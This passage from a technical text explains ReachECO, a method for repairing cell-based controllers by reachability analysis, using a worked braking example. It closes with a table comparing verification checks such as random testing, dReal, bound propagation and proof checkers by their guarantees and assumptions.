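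In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues presented a repair method, ReachECO, for controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one action for each. It works as follows:

1. Compute the reachable states step by step until some of them lead to an unsafe state.
2. Look for a different action that keeps those states safe for one step.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for actions that keep the system safe for two steps, then go back another and look for three, and so on.
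4. Change the controller's action in the cells concerned, and repeat the analysis from the earliest step that the change affects.

A version of the first section's integer loop shows why a repair may have to go back several steps. At each step, x = x + y, and the controller either brakes, which adds 1 to y, or leaves y unchanged. Suppose it brakes only when x ≤ 3. From (9,−3), the vehicle passes through (6,−3), (3,−3) and (0,−2) and reaches the unsafe state (−2,−1). At (0,−2), it is too late to brake, because both actions lead to x = −2. It is also too late at (3,−3), because x will be 0 at the next step and negative after that. Braking at (6,−3) leads to (3,−2), (1,−1) and (0,0), so the repair is to brake there. This state is on the edge of the loop's largest invariant, where x = y(y−1)/2.

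Two failures may require different actions in the same cell, so ReachECO collects all the requirements and looks for a controller that satisfies them together. It also records regions from which no available action can prevent a violation, and treats them as unsafe from then on. Kresse and colleagues prove that the method always stops and that any controller it certifies is safe, either for a fixed number of steps or, if the reachable sets stop changing, for unlimited time. The method can also return "unknown". If it searches all available actions, it finds a repair whenever one exists within its approximate model of the plant.

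The method repaired unsafe controllers for adaptive cruise control, docking and a car, leaving their behaviour the same outside the changed cells. An ordinary neural controller has no such cells, since changing a weight can affect its output almost everywhere, so the method does not apply to it directly.

The kinds of check differ in what a positive result guarantees and in what one has to assume.

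| Check | What a positive result guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | A bound on the failure rate, with a stated confidence | Tests resemble actual use; the simulator is accurate |
| Quantifier elimination, as in NIL | The condition holds for all real numbers | The formulas are polynomial, apart from special cases; the problem is small |
| dReal, answer "unsat" | No violation in a bounded region | The deployed network matches the formula; the solver has no relevant bugs |
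| Mixed-integer optimisation | No violation in a bounded region | Network and plant are piecewise linear; the solver's rounding is harmless |
| Bound propagation with splitting | The condition holds throughout a box | The bounds allow for rounding; the verifier has no relevant bugs |
| Reachability analysis with a fixed horizon | No unsafe state within the analysed steps | The plant model and the controller's timing are accurate |
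| Reachability analysis whose sets stop moving | No unsafe state at any time | The same, for as long as the system runs |
| Proof with an independent checker | The verifier's conclusion follows from the formulas | The small checker is correct; the formulas describe the real system |
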